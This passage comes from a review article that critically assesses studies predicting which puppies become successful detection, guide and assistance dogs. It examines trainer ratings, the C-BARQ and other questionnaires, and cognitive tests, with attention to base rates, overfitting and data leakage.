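The trainers' early ratings may have failed because they gave too little weight to environmental soundness. In a formula fitted to the three-month ratings, the work scores had 82% of the weight and environmental soundness had 18%. By 12 months the two had about equal weight. The soundness scores were also less closely related to one another at first. At three months, no two of the scores for surfaces, people, vehicles and excitability correlated above 0.4, so a puppy that balked at a grate was not much more likely than others to be nervous of strangers.

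Auburn University's *Core Behavioral Domains for Explosives Detection Canines* (2026) nonetheless presents environmental soundness as the most consistent predictor of failure "across ages, cohorts, and disciplines". That fairly describes Auburn's older dogs. At three months, the claim depends largely on the 60 dogs of the 2021 study, because in Zheng and colleagues' data the soundness scores alone were 59% accurate at that age. The missing startle scores might have been more accurate. Auburn University's *Early Prediction of Explosive Detection Canine Success* (2026) is more cautious, describing early identification as having only "modest reliability".

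### Littermates as a predictor

At three and six months, the most important variables in the full model were the dog's litter and the ages of its mother and father. Littermates share the same parents' ages, so these largely identify the litter. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best early predictor of a dog's success is how its littermates do, and suggest that genes are responsible.

A breeder can't use the litter label to predict a three-month-old puppy's outcome, because nobody yet knows how its littermates will turn out. But unless the researchers kept whole litters together when they held dogs back for testing, the model's training data could have included the outcomes of a test dog's littermates. Even so, the full model was only two points better than guessing at three months. The method of ranking variables also tends to favour those with many possible values, such as a label for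 dozens of litters.

Genes plausibly explain part of this. *Genome scanning of behavioral selection in a canine olfactory detection breeding cohort* (Eyre, Zapata and colleagues, 2022) linked six regions of the genome to behavioural failure in another American programme. At Auburn, 24 of the 26 chocolate-coloured dogs succeeded, apparently because many were close relatives. But littermates also go through the prisons together and reach buyers at the same time, so most of a litter may sell if demand is high that month.

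Demand could considerably affect whether a dog succeeds. Among the dogs in the 2018 study, 80% succeeded after the researchers excluded medical failures, compared with 47% of those born in 2018 and 2019. The later dogs may have been worse, but there may also have been fewer buyers, or choosier ones. In 2021, Lazarowski and colleagues warned that selection is a subjective measure that changes with supply and demand. A breeder could separate the effects of genes and timing by comparing litters born to the same parents in different years.

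### Whether the trainers' ratings affect the outcome

At 12 months, a single rating from the trainer predicted success about as well as all the other measures combined. Zheng and colleagues tried to reproduce this rating with a formula based on five behaviour scores. The formula's output correlated with the trainers' ratings at 0.84 to 0.89, but its accuracy at 12 months was 62%, compared with 74% for the trainers' ratings.

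Part of that gap comes from where the researchers set the cut-off. At 12 months the formula marked 94 of the 180 dogs as failures, although only 65 failed. A cut-off low enough to pass every dog would have been 64% accurate. The formula's results look better when judged by the dogs it passed, based on figures worked out from the published percentages.

| Age | Dogs the formula passed | Of these, capable | Capable dogs it rejected |
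|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98 | 64 (65%) | 51 of 115 |
| 12 months | 86 | 66 (77%) | 49 of 115 |

The formula would help a buyer somewhat in choosing among year-old dogs, since 77% of the dogs it passed were capable, compared with 64% of all dogs. But Auburn would lose 49 good dogs by relying on it. At three months, the puppies it passed were hardly better than the rest.

The trainers may also have known things that the scores left out. Some had worked with the dogs during final training, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that they drew on their daily observations. The ratings may themselves have influenced the outcomes they predicted, because Auburn's staff decide which dogs to show to buyers and which to keep for breeding. If a trainer rates a dog 2 and other staff then hold it back, the dog counts as a failure and the rating looks accurate, even if a buyer would have accepted the dog.

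Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that the trainers did not differ significantly in their scoring, that several independent buyers determined most outcomes, and that trainers gave the overall rating only after completing the standard scores. The point about buyers is the strongest. Agreement among trainers doesn't reduce the risk, because trainers who agree would hold back the same dogs. Lazarowski and colleagues gave a fuller answer in 2018, explaining that Auburn withheld only dogs that plainly couldn't do the work and had a strong financial reason to show buyers any dog with even a marginal chance.

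That makes a large bias less likely, but all three Auburn studies grouped the dogs that staff withheld with those that buyers turned down. Counting only the dogs that buyers saw would show how well the rating predicts an independent decision. The bias also can't have been strong from the start, because the three-month ratings didn't predict the outcome. They would have if trainers had formed an opinion of each puppy at three months and acted on it for the rest of the year.

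### Improvement over the year

The TSA programme also tested its dogs four times, at three, six, nine and 12 months, but volunteers raised the dogs at home. Each round included the search for a scented towel and a walk somewhere busier than the last, first in a general store, then in a woodworking shop, an airport cargo area and finally a passenger terminal. At 12 months, trainers from a separate section of the TSA decided which dogs to accept for training.

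McGarrity and colleagues studied 52 of these dogs, and the trainers accepted 43. Their four statistical models classified 44 to 46 dogs correctly, while guessing "accepted" every time would have been right for 43. The researchers fitted and tested the models on the same dogs, so the models may be no better than that guess for new dogs.

McGarrity and colleagues found that dogs whose hunt drive rose faster than average over the year were more likely to be accepted (p = 0.01), but a dog's average hunt drive over the year made no significant difference (p = 0.23). For environmental stability, both the average and the improvement predicted acceptance. The study compared improvement with the average for the whole year, so it doesn't show how well a score at any one age would have predicted acceptance, although Lazarowski and colleagues later summarised it as showing that improvement predicted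 selection and scores at a single age did not.

Improvement and late scores are also hard to tell apart. If a dog takes the test at four evenly spaced ages, the slope of the best straight line through its scores is

improvement per three months = 0.3 × (12-month score − 3-month score) + 0.1 × (9-month score − 6-month score)

McGarrity and colleagues used a more elaborate version, but the same logic applies. Suppose that only the 12-month score is related to acceptance and the three-month score is noise. Dogs with high 12-month scores will then tend to have steep slopes, so improvement will predict acceptance even though how a dog reached its final score doesn't matter.

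The Auburn ratings follow the same pattern. Capable dogs and failures had similar ratings at three months, but by 12 months the capable dogs' ratings had risen by an average of 30%, while the failures' had stayed flat. This difference in improvement adds little to the finding that later ratings predict outcomes better, because groups with similar ratings at first and different ratings later must have improved by different amounts. To show that improvement itself matters, researchers would have to compare dogs with the same rating at 12 months and see whether those that had started lower were more likely to succeed.

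The 2018 Auburn study hints that the route might matter. Among the dogs that failed, scores for environmental soundness dropped sharply between six and ten months, when the dogs moved from the prisons back to the university. Lazarowski and colleagues suggest that the move may have been too much for less resilient dogs, or that dogs go through a fearful stage at about that age. If the move was responsible, a trainer might learn more from how a dog copes with a real upheaval than from another ten-minute test with statues and noises.

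Eyre, Zapata and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning prediction and classification of behavioral selection*, analysed a much larger TSA group of 628 Labradors, though many dogs lacked some scores. They tried three kinds of model on two tests at four ages, and evaluated each model on dogs left out of its training. At three months, no model identified more than 21% of the dogs that the TSA later eliminated for behaviour, and on the walk none identified more than 5%. The best result came from the search test at 12 months. The published figures are consistent with an evaluation on about 105 dogs, 22 of which the TSA eliminated. The model correctly predicted eight of those eliminations, missed the other 14, and wrongly marked no accepted dogs for elimination. It was 87% accurate, compared with about 79% for always guessing "accepted". Because this was the best of 24 results, it probably benefited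 from some luck.

Eyre and colleagues then gave the models all the scores from three months onwards, which should have improved the predictions if changes in a dog's scores over the year contained extra information. The models identified at most a quarter of the eliminated dogs, fewer than the best model had identified from the 12-month search test alone. This is weak evidence that the changes contain no extra information, because far fewer dogs had complete records and the models may have had too few failures to learn from.

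## Questionnaires and tests at five to twelve months

Trainers at Auburn and the TSA scored their dogs in short sessions a few months apart. Guide- and assistance-dog schools can also ask the volunteer who has lived with a young dog for months, or the supervisor who visits it. Their answers modestly predict outcomes once the dog is about five months old, and work best for identifying the dogs most likely to fail.

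### What months of observation can add

A short test can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose a dog lunges at other dogs on one walk in 20. A test that includes one meeting with another dog has a 5% chance of revealing this. A volunteer who has taken the dog on 60 walks has a 95% chance of having seen it.

Long observation also evens out good and bad days. If *r* is the reliability of a score from one day, the reliability of an average over *n* days is

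reliability of average = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If one day's score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten days' scores has a reliability of 0.81. If the trait's true correlation with qualifying is 0.5 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.26 using one day's score and 0.43 using the ten-day average.

The formula assumes that errors differ from day to day, but people's errors don't always. A volunteer who finds all young dogs excitable will make the same mistake every day, and averaging won't remove it. Bray, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes*, point out that nearly every dog has a different rater and that nobody can check the answers. A questionnaire therefore predicts better than a test only if the extra observation outweighs the differences between raters.

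### Supervisors' ratings of 1,401 guide dogs

In the largest study at the British charity Guide Dogs, supervisors rated the dogs rather than volunteers doing so. The 54 supervisors visited their dogs every month or two and rated them at five, eight and 12 months, based on their behaviour over the previous three months. For each of 39 items, such as "Is easy to control", the supervisor marked a point on a 100-millimetre line, usually running from "Never" to "Almost Always". Supervisors who didn't know the answer could ask the volunteer. Harvey and colleagues grouped most of the items into seven scales and compared the scores with the outcomes of 1,200 dogs, of which 816 qualified and 384 were withdrawn for behaviour.

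The table shows roughly how much higher the odds of withdrawal were for a dog one standard deviation worse than average on each scale. These figures were converted from the published test statistics.

| Scale | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| General anxiety | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Trainability | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Excitability | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
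| Body sensitivity (dislike of handling or equipment) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Stair anxiety | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Distractibility | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.2 |

Adaptability at 12 months was the best predictor and was scored from only two items: how well the dog adapts to new situations and how quickly it recovers from a fright. A dog scoring one standard deviation above average had about a 78% chance of qualifying, compared with 59% for a dog one standard deviation below.

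Combining the scales did not improve the predictions. Harvey and colleagues suggest this is because dogs fail for many different reasons, but overlap between the scales may be a better explanation. An anxious dog usually also scores badly for adaptability, so the second score adds little information.

Supervisors' ratings were fairly consistent over time, with an average correlation of 0.58 between five and eight months, 0.63 between eight and 12 months, and 0.48 between five and 12 months. However, each dog had only one supervisor, so some of this consistency may come from supervisors sticking to an early opinion. The researchers withheld the scores from Guide Dogs until training ended, but they couldn't stop supervisors from telling trainers what they thought of a dog.

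### How well the warning flags worked

To make the ratings useful for decisions about individual dogs, Harvey and colleagues designed a system of coloured flags. Using 837 of the dogs, they looked for a point on each scale beyond which every dog had been withdrawn, and gave any dog past it a red flag. They gave a green flag to dogs past a point at the other end beyond which every dog had qualified. A yellow flag meant a dog was more likely than not to be withdrawn. They then applied these thresholds to the whole year's dogs. They recommended using red and yellow flags only at eight and 12 months, because those flags had worked poorly at five.

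| Flag | Withdrawn for behaviour | Qualified | Share with the predicted outcome | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 32 | 10 | 76% | 32% |
| Yellow | 72 | 68 | 51% | 32% |
| Green | 12 | 69 | 85% | 68% |

The paper's abstract reports that the thresholds identified 8.4% of dogs withdrawn for behaviour and 8.5% of qualified dogs, with 84% and 85% "specificity". The 8.4% and 8.5% are usually called sensitivity, and the 84% and 85% positive predictive value. The 84% also seems to be a mistake, since 32 of the 42 dogs with red flags were withdrawn for behaviour, which is 76%. Specificity in the usual sense was almost 99% for red flags, because only ten of the 816 qualified dogs had one.

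The flags would probably do worse with new dogs. The researchers had chosen thresholds that made no mistakes among the original 837 dogs, so the 22 wrong red and green flags must have come either from the 363 dogs they added later or from their recalculation of everyone's scores. If all the mistakes were among the 363 added dogs, and those dogs received flags at the same rate as the others, the flags were no better than guessing for them. About 13 would have had red flags, of which tenqualified, and about 24 would have had green flags, of which 12 were withdrawn.

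The true result is probably less bad. Each threshold was right next to the score of a dog with the wrong outcome, so even a slight recalculation could have moved several of the original dogs across it. Counting the new dogs' flags separately would settle the question. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the thresholds on separate dogs, and advise Guide Dogs to check them every year.

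If the school had removed every dog as soon as it got a red flag, it would have saved 499 weeks in volunteers' homes and 258 weeks of formal training, but lost ten guide dogs. Yellow flags are too inaccurate to justify removing a dog, but a school could use them to decide which dogs get extra help.

### A practical test in village halls

*Test-retest reliability and predictive validity of a juvenile guide dog behavior test* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier practical test by the same team on 93 of the charity's young dogs. Volunteers brought their dogs to village halls and similar places when the dogs were five and eight months old. In under 20 minutes, each dog met a stranger, obeyed commands, put its head through a ring for a treat and wore a tea towel on its back. Outside, it walked past sausages on paper plates, plastic pigeons and a toy robin that a hidden remote-controlled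 car pulled along.

| | 5 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs that qualified or were withdrawn for behaviour | 73 | 72 |
| Accuracy of always guessing "qualified" | 71% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the test | 80% | 87% |

These results look better than the questionnaire's, but the researchers fitted and tested their statistical models on the same dogs. They recorded more than 30 measures and considered any with a p value below 0.1, so at least three would be expected to pass by chance. Ten passed at each age, so some of the links are probably real. But only one measure, how long the dog paid attention to the food, was significantly related to the outcome at both ages.

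Some of the other predictors are hard to interpret. Dogs that shook themselves after the handling tests at five months were more likely to qualify, but shaking at five months did not predict shaking at eight months. One passage in the paper links greeting the stranger in a low posture at eight months with success, while another links it with withdrawal.

Harvey and colleagues later compared the 8% they had found for the questionnaire with 87% for the practical test at eight months. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 8% is the share of withdrawn dogs that the red flags caught, while the 87% matches the practical test's overall accuracy. With a cut-off of a 60% chance of withdrawal, the practical test caught half of the withdrawn dogs, and 80% of the dogs it marked were withdrawn. That is about eight correct warnings and two false ones, too few to show that the test is better than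 the questionnaire.

The test results and supervisors' ratings of the same dogs agreed somewhat on excitability and distractibility but hardly at all on anxiety. The researchers had deliberately left out anything likely to cause strong fear. This was kinder to the dogs, but it meant the test could reveal little about fear, which supervisors could observe at other times, such as when a lorry passed.

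### The C-BARQ in thousands of dogs

Many American schools use the C-BARQ, a 100-item questionnaire that takes a volunteer 10 to 15 minutes. Most items concern problems such as fear, aggression and distress when left alone, each scored from 0 to 4. In an earlier questionnaire, described in *Development and validation of a novel method for evaluating behavior and temperament* (Serpell and Hsu, 2001), volunteers rated 1,097 one-year-old prospective guide dogs on 40 scales.

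Duffy and Serpell (2012) tested the C-BARQ at five guide- and service-dog organisations, using ratings at six and 12 months. Bray and colleagues (2021) report in their review that the sample was 7,696 dogs. According to Amirhosseini and colleagues, successful dogs had better scores on 27 of 36 traits, and pulling hard on the leash was the best predictor of failure. About two traits would differ significantly by chance, so the C-BARQ clearly captures something relevant. But with so many dogs, even a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can be significant. The full questionnaire ranked a randomly chosen successful dog above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 64 to 72% of the time, which is a better guide to how well it predicts outcomes.

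Bray and colleagues went further in 2019 by building a statistical model from two-thirds of their dogs and testing its predictions on the rest. They used C-BARQ ratings of 3,569 dogs at about one year old from Canine Companions for Independence, a Californian assistance-dog organisation. They did the same with a ten-minute test that professional trainers gave to 5,967 dogs at about 18 months, just after the dogs arrived for formal training. In that test, a stranger examines the dog, a rubbish bag falls towards it, someone drags a chain across metal, and a hooded figure yells and bangs a cane on the ground. The dog also encounters a life-sized stuffed sheepdog and a rag that moves like prey.

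| | C-BARQ at about 12 months | Trainers' test at about 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always guessing "released" | 60% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the model | 68% | 66% |
| Released for behaviour, among the tenth ranked lowest | 92% | 85% |
| Graduated, among the tenth ranked highest | 62% | 72% |

Volunteers' answers were therefore about as useful as a professional test given six months later. As Bray and colleagues note, the C-BARQ was much less accurate for the most promising dogs than for the least promising. Still, the most promising dogs had a 62% chance of graduating, considerably better than the 40% rate for all the dogs.

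If the organisation had dropped the lowest-ranked tenth before formal training, it would have excluded about 15% of the dogs that failed and about 2% of those that graduated. The graduation rate would have risen from 40% to about 44%. Dropping the lowest fifth would have excluded about 28% of the failures and 7 or 8% of the graduates. By comparison, the British puppy test picked out about 8% of the dogs that failed and almost none of those that succeeded.

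Two details of the method may make the C-BARQ look slightly better than it is. The model also included breed, sex, coat colour, training region and year, so some of the model's accuracy may come from differences between training centres or over time. The researchers used each dog's outcome to fill in missing answers, even for the dogs they held back for testing, but this probably had little effect because they excluded dogs with more than four missing values.

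Combining the C-BARQ with the trainers' test improved overall accuracy little or not at all. Among the 2,990 dogs that had both, accuracy was 65% for the C-BARQ alone, 63% for the test alone and 64 or 67% for the combination, depending on the method. For the lowest-ranked fifth, accuracy rose from 81% with the C-BARQ alone to 86% with both, but that fifth contained only about 200 dogs, so the improvement could be due to chance.

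Amirhosseini and colleagues reported higher accuracy in 2025, using machine learning on C-BARQ scores from Canine Companions and The Seeing Eye, a guide-dog school in New Jersey. They predicted whether each dog would graduate, be released for behaviour or be selected for breeding. Their best model was 75% accurate at six months and 80% at 12 months for Canine Companions, and 70% and 71% for The Seeing Eye. Because only 5 or 6% of the dogs became breeders, they made the groups more equal in size by adding artificial records, each a blend of the records of two similar dogs.

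The paper describes creating artificial dogs before setting dogs aside for testing, so the test group may have included artificial dogs whose real "parents" were in the training data. Such dogs are much easier to classify than new ones. The published figures fit this explanation, because 80% accuracy in a test group with equal numbers of all three outcomes implies an average specificity of 90%, which is what the paper reports. If so, about nine in ten of the Canine Companions "breeders" were artificial, and the 80% would not show how accurate the model is with real dogs.

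### Fear and odd habits in Swedish army dogs

Foyer and colleagues' 2014 study used an adapted C-BARQ for 71 German shepherds bred for the Swedish Armed Forces. Host families rated the dogs at 14 months, and the army gave them its temperament test at about 17 months. According to the abstract reprinted by Faunalytics, fear of strangers and fear of objects or situations each had a correlation of −0.35 with dogs' scores on the army's index of expected success. Together, the significant C-BARQ categories explained 29.5% of the variation in test results.

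With 71 dogs, the true correlation for either kind of fear could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to −0.54. The 29.5% is probably too high, because the researchers selected the categories that were significant in the same dogs. The study also compared the questionnaire with another test only three months later, so it doesn't show which dogs went on to do well in service.

Dogs whose families described them as restless or prone to chasing shadows did better on the army's test. Foyer and colleagues took this as a reason to re-examine what the army selects for. If the test rewards behaviour that makes dogs hard to live with or work with, a questionnaire that accurately predicts test results will favour that behaviour too.

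### Distraction, and who notices it

The C-BARQ has no scale for distractibility, although a guide dog that sniffs at food or pulls towards another dog can endanger the person it is guiding. Guide Dogs therefore uses its own 39-item questionnaire for volunteers. Hunt, England and colleagues compared it with the C-BARQ in *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire* (2020). They mixed the items from both and asked the volunteers raising 359 eight-month-old dogs to answer them all. They had outcomes for 261 British dogs, of which 171 qualified and 90 were withdrawn for behaviour.

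The table shows roughly how much the odds of qualifying changed for each extra standard deviation on a scale. A figure below 1 means higher scorers were less likely to qualify, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Trait | C-BARQ | Guide Dogs' questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Distractibility | No scale | 0.57* |
| Excitability | 0.77* | 0.65* |
| Distress when left alone | 0.73* | 1.03 |
| Attachment and attention-seeking | 0.87 | 0.76* |
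| Chasing animals | 0.93 | 0.77* |
| Trainability | 1.19 | 1.36* |
| Fear or anxiety | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity to touch | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The C-BARQ figures for excitability, distress, chasing and sensitivity to touch are converted from the published test statistics, because the paper's odds ratios for these traits don't seem to be for one standard deviation. The other figures are the paper's own odds ratios. The paper's odds ratio for distress, 0.298, has a very wide margin of error, which suggests that it is for a whole point on the C-BARQ's 0-to-4 scale, a much bigger step than one standard deviation. If it were for one standard deviation, distress would be by far the strongest predictor.

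Hunt and colleagues conclude that their questionnaire suits British guide dogs better than the C-BARQ does, partly because five of its scales predicted success and only two of the C-BARQ's did. Counting significant results exaggerates the difference, because the two questionnaires gave similar figures for most traits and 261 dogs are too few to reliably distinguish 0.65 from 0.77. The main advantage of the British questionnaire is its distractibility scale. A dog one standard deviation less distractible than average had about a 77% chance of qualifying, compared with 52% for a dog one standard deviation more distractible.

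This result is surprising because supervisors' ratings of distractibility at eight months had predicted almost nothing at the same school. The earlier study was much larger, and chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Volunteers may see more of this behaviour, such as a dog noticing food on a table, because they live with the dog, while a supervisor visits every month or two. The items also differed slightly, and the school may have become stricter about distraction. Having supervisors and volunteers rate the same dogs on the same items would show whether living with a dog makes the difference.

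Fear was not a significant predictor in either questionnaire, but it was in other large studies. The 2021 review by Bray and colleagues lists two in which ratings of fear predicted failure, one using foster families' ratings of 5,340 guide and service dogs and the other using puppy raisers' ratings of 1,561 Labradors. All 33 studies in the review found at least one measure that predicted success. That is weak evidence for any single measure, because most of the studies tested many measures and researchers often don't publish studies that find nothing. Fear and distraction are more believable predictors because they recur across schools and kinds of rater.

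### Repeated checklists at one American school

Guiding Eyes for the Blind scores its dogs on the Behavior Checklist up to eight times. Between the puppy test and formal training, a trainer watches each dog walk through a public place with its volunteer, usually at four months and again at eight or ten months. Some dogs repeat the walk at 13 months. At about 18 months, the dog takes a formal test with an unfamiliar handler. Its instructor then scores it midway through training and at the end.

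Hilby and colleagues found that scores agreed best when the assessments were of the same kind and three to six months apart. For resilience, kappa was 0.84 between the walks at eight and 13 months, and still 0.72 between those at four and 13 months, so having the same setting and handler may matter as much as the time between assessments. The test at 18 months agreed poorly with most other assessments. Hilby and colleagues suggest that a school short of staff could use only the walk at four months.

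That advice depends on how the school summarises the scores. The kappas of 0.84 and 0.72 come from averaging all the resilience items. When the researchers used each dog's lowest resilience score instead, no pair of assessments had a kappa above 0.37. The lowest score is often the more important one, because schools can release a dog over one serious problem.

Poor scores often didn't last. When each group of items was represented by its lowest score, on average only 12 to 25% of dogs with a poor early score also had a poor later one. Between the middle and end of formal training, the figure was 40 to 62%. Hilby and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to socialisation and training, but dogs released for poor scores are again missing from the later records.

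Suppose 100 dogs score poorly on a walk, and the school releases the 50 it considers hopeless. If ten of the remaining 50 score poorly next time, the records will show that only 20% of poor scores persisted. But if the 50 released dogs would all have scored poorly again, the true figure is 60%. The records would look the same if the school had released 50 dogs it could have helped. To find out which had happened, Guiding Eyes would have to keep and train some of the dogs it would normally release.

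## Problem-solving tests and brain scans

Questionnaires such as the C-BARQ mostly cover fear, excitability and bad habits. Some researchers have looked instead for dogs that fail because they are poor at solving problems, remembering things or reading people. Adult dogs' scores on tests of these skills are somewhat related to success, but predictions based on them have done no better on new dogs than guessing that every dog will graduate. Puppies' scores barely predict their scores on the same tests as adults.

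### Pointing hands, puzzles and locked boxes

A temperament test records how a dog reacts, for example whether it backs away from an umbrella. A cognitive test records whether a dog can work something out, remember it, resist an obvious but wrong move, or use a person's signal. *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits Linked to Success* (MacLean and Bray, 2019) describes a set of these tests for future assistance dogs.

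In the pointing test, the experimenter shows the dog some food, then hides it in one of two places behind a screen so the dog can't see which. The experimenter points to the right place, reaching across the body with the opposite arm, and the dog chooses. Each dog gets 12 tries. In another version, the experimenter puts a small yellow block beside the food instead of pointing. In control trials with no signal, dogs choose correctly about half the time, so they are not finding the food by smell.

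To get food from a multi-step puzzle, a dog must make two or more moves in sequence. Researchers time the dog and note how much it persists with a move that has already failed (perseveration). The adult dogs in MacLean and Bray's study took about 80 seconds on average to solve each of two puzzles.

In the unsolvable task, the dog first learns to push the lid off a clear container to get the food inside. The experimenter then fixes the lid in place and, in each of four 30-second trials, records how long the dog works at the container and how long it looks at the experimenter's face. Researchers devised the task to compare dogs with wolves used to people. The dogs looked back at the person sooner and for longer, according to *Personality and Cognitive Profiles of Animal-Assisted Intervention Dogs and Pet Dogs*.

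Cognitive and temperament tests overlap in practice, because nervousness alone may make a dog slow to solve a puzzle. *A Longitudinal Study Of Maternal Style, Young Adult Temperament And Cognition* (2018), a doctoral dissertation on guide-dog candidates, found that dividing the tasks into cognitive and temperament groups fitted the dogs' scores poorly.

### Puzzle solving at The Seeing Eye

The dissertation drew on the same dogs as *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success* (Bray, Sammel and colleagues, 2017), which followed 98 puppies from birth at The Seeing Eye. The dogs took the tests at 14 to 17 months, after returning from their volunteer homes, according to a University of Arizona press release, *Successful guide dogs have 'tough love' moms, study finds* (2017). Dogs were more likely to be withdrawn from the program if they were slow to solve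 a multi-step puzzle and kept repeating failed moves, or if they barked or whined sooner at an unfamiliar object, such as a mechanical cat.

Puzzle solving was still associated with success after the dissertation's analysis controlled for temperament, so nervousness probably doesn't explain the whole link. Problem-solving is also plausibly useful to a guide dog, which has to get around obstacles it wasn't trained for. The young adult dogs' results predicted outcomes better than their mothers' behaviour did, although puppies with very attentive mothers were more likely to fail.

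The study was small for the number of things it tested. It included 11 tasks, according to dvm360's *Helicopter Parenting and Guide Dog Training Success*, but only 98 dogs. About 70% of dogs that enter training at the school succeed, which would mean only about 30 of the 98 failed. The article also reports that a stronger reaction to an opening umbrella was associated with success in golden retrievers but not in Labradors. Chance easily produces such a difference when researchers divide a small group by breed. The puzzle result has better support, but it needs repeating in other dogs.

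### Twenty-five tasks for assistance dogs

In *Enhanced Selection of Assistance and Explosive Detection Dogs Using Cognitive Measures*, MacLean and Hare (2018) gave 25 tasks to 164 assistance dogs at Canine Companions before the dogs had finished training. Trainers did not see the scores when they decided which dogs graduated. MacLean and Hare analysed 111 of these dogs, whose average age was two, and picked out the 11 most promising measures. They used these measures to build eight kinds of statistical model, then tested the models' predictions on 121 other dogs.

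| | First group | New dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs analysed | 111 | 121 |
| Accuracy of always guessing "graduate" | 68% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the eight models | 64 to 72% | 64 to 76% |
| Chance of ranking a random graduate above a random released dog | 55 to 76% | 52 to 61% |
| Average accuracy for the quarter ranked highest | 87% | 86% |

None of the models predicted outcomes for new dogs more accurately than guessing "graduate" every time. Even the best model ranked dogs less well than the C-BARQ did in its large study of guide and service dogs, where the equivalent figure was 64 to 72%.

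MacLean and Hare suggest that performance fell because more of the new dogs graduated, but the way they chose their measures is a likelier explanation. They used all 111 dogs in the first group to choose the 11 measures, so the figures for that group were probably too high, even though they come from dogs held back for testing. A change in the graduation rate can lower accuracy, but it shouldn't by itself affect how well a model ranks graduates above released dogs, and that ranking also got worse.

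The models were most accurate for the dogs they ranked highest. Their forecasts for the top quarter of the new dogs were right for about 26 dogs out of 30 (86%), compared with about 23 out of 30 (77%) for dogs picked at random. MacLean and Hare see this as the most practical use of the tests. Eyre and colleagues go further in their 2022 genetic study, writing that cognitive tests were "far better at predicting success" than measures of problem behaviour such as the C-BARQ. That claim doesn't account for base rates. Among dogs with the best C-BARQ predictions, 62% graduated, compared with 40% overall. This is a bigger improvement than from 77% to 86%, although the C-BARQ figure is for the top tenth of dogs, not the top quarter.

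Some individual results were in the same direction in both groups. Graduates made more eye contact with the experimenter when they couldn't open the container and when the experimenter interrupted a game. They also tended to be better at working out where food was by ruling out the other place. The review by Bray and colleagues lists an older study that fits with the eye-contact result. Among 40 dogs tested for service work, trainers gave better ratings to those that tried to engage a silent, staring person. But in MacLean and Hare's first group, graduates were better at telling smells apart and worse at keeping track of hidden food as it moved, and both differences reversed in the second group.

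The results also apply only to dogs that cooperated. MacLean and Hare left out 24 dogs from the first group because they quit more than two tasks, and 26 from the second because they lacked scores on more than two measures. If dogs that refuse tasks are also more likely to fail training, refusals might help a school predict outcomes in a way these models couldn't.

### Different predictors for detection dogs

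MacLean and Hare gave the same tasks to 222 Labradors at a company that supplied explosives-detection dogs. The dogs were about four years old on average, and some had already worked abroad or in the field, so the study mostly compared test scores with the performance of trained dogs. The company had no single definition of success, so the researchers judged it from training logs, surveys of trainers and supervisors, evaluations after deployment, and whether the company considered a dog fit for further work. They then tried the eight most promising measures on 90 new dogs.

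The last column gives the average link with performance in the new dogs, on a scale roughly like a correlation. An asterisk marks results that were significant in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Link in the first group | Average link in the new dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering where food is after a distraction | Positive | 0.14* |
| Following a pointing hand | Positive | 0.07* |
| Remembering where food is after a delay | Positive | 0.07 |
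| Telling smells apart | Positive | 0.00 |
| Using visual clues to find food | Positive | −0.05 |
| Using a block placed beside the food | Positive | −0.08 |
| Paw preference when handling an object | Negative | 0.13 |
| Persisting at the unsolvable task | Negative | 0.02 |

MacLean and Hare conclude that short-term memory and sensitivity to gestures are "reliably associated" with detection-dog performance. The table gives little support for "reliably". A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance, and one of 0.07 for about 0.5%. Two measures, the block and paw preference, were correlated with performance in the opposite direction to the prediction, about as strongly as the two starred measures were in the predicted direction. The significance tests also treated eight ratings of the same 70 or so dogs as independent results, which makes a pattern look more certain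 than it is.

The best predictors for assistance dogs, eye contact and reasoning by elimination, were different from those for detection dogs. MacLean and Hare reasonably attribute this to the dogs' work. An assistance dog works close to one person and has to pay attention to that person's face, while a detection dog works off the leash at a distance and has to follow gestures and remember where it has searched. A school could reasonably choose tests that suit its own work. But the links are weak and success was defined differently for the two groups, so some of the difference in predictors could be chance.

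### What it means when a dog looks back

Results from the unsolvable task are particularly hard to interpret. In MacLean and Hare's first group of detection dogs, those that spent longer working at the locked container did worse on six measures of performance, but there was no sign of this in the new dogs. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, a study of puppies, reports that among detection dogs Lazarowski and colleagues tested at 11 months, those that looked longer at the experimenter were more likely to qualify a month later. MacLean and Hare's first group provides little support for this, since looking at the experimenter was linked to worse performance on two measures and better performance on one.

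The results so far are mixed, and *Does Nose Work Training Affect Dog Executive Function and Physical Fitness* overstates their consistency when it says that the unsolvable task and tests in which a dog chooses between hiding places have "consistently shown promise" for identifying good detection dogs.

A dog's looks at a person are hard to interpret, partly because the dog may be asking for help or may have given up on the container and be looking at the most interesting thing left in the room. Since each trial is short, a dog that spends longer at the container also has less time to look at anyone. Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer (2022), in *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up*, used a modified version of the task to separate the two explanations. The answer affects how breeders should use the test, because asking a person for help seems useful in an assistance dog, but detection dogs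 need to keep searching on their own, so their breeders would not want to select the ones that give up soonest.

### The same tests at nine weeks

MacLean and Bray tested 168 puppies at Canine Companions at about nine weeks old, in three sessions of roughly 45 minutes on consecutive days. In a pilot study, most of the tasks had not worked with puppies under eight weeks. The researchers retested 160 of the dogs at an average age of 1.8 years, after volunteers had raised them in homes across the western United States.

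One task measures self-control. The puppy learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a clear cylinder, and the puppy has to go round to the open end instead of pushing straight at the food it can see.

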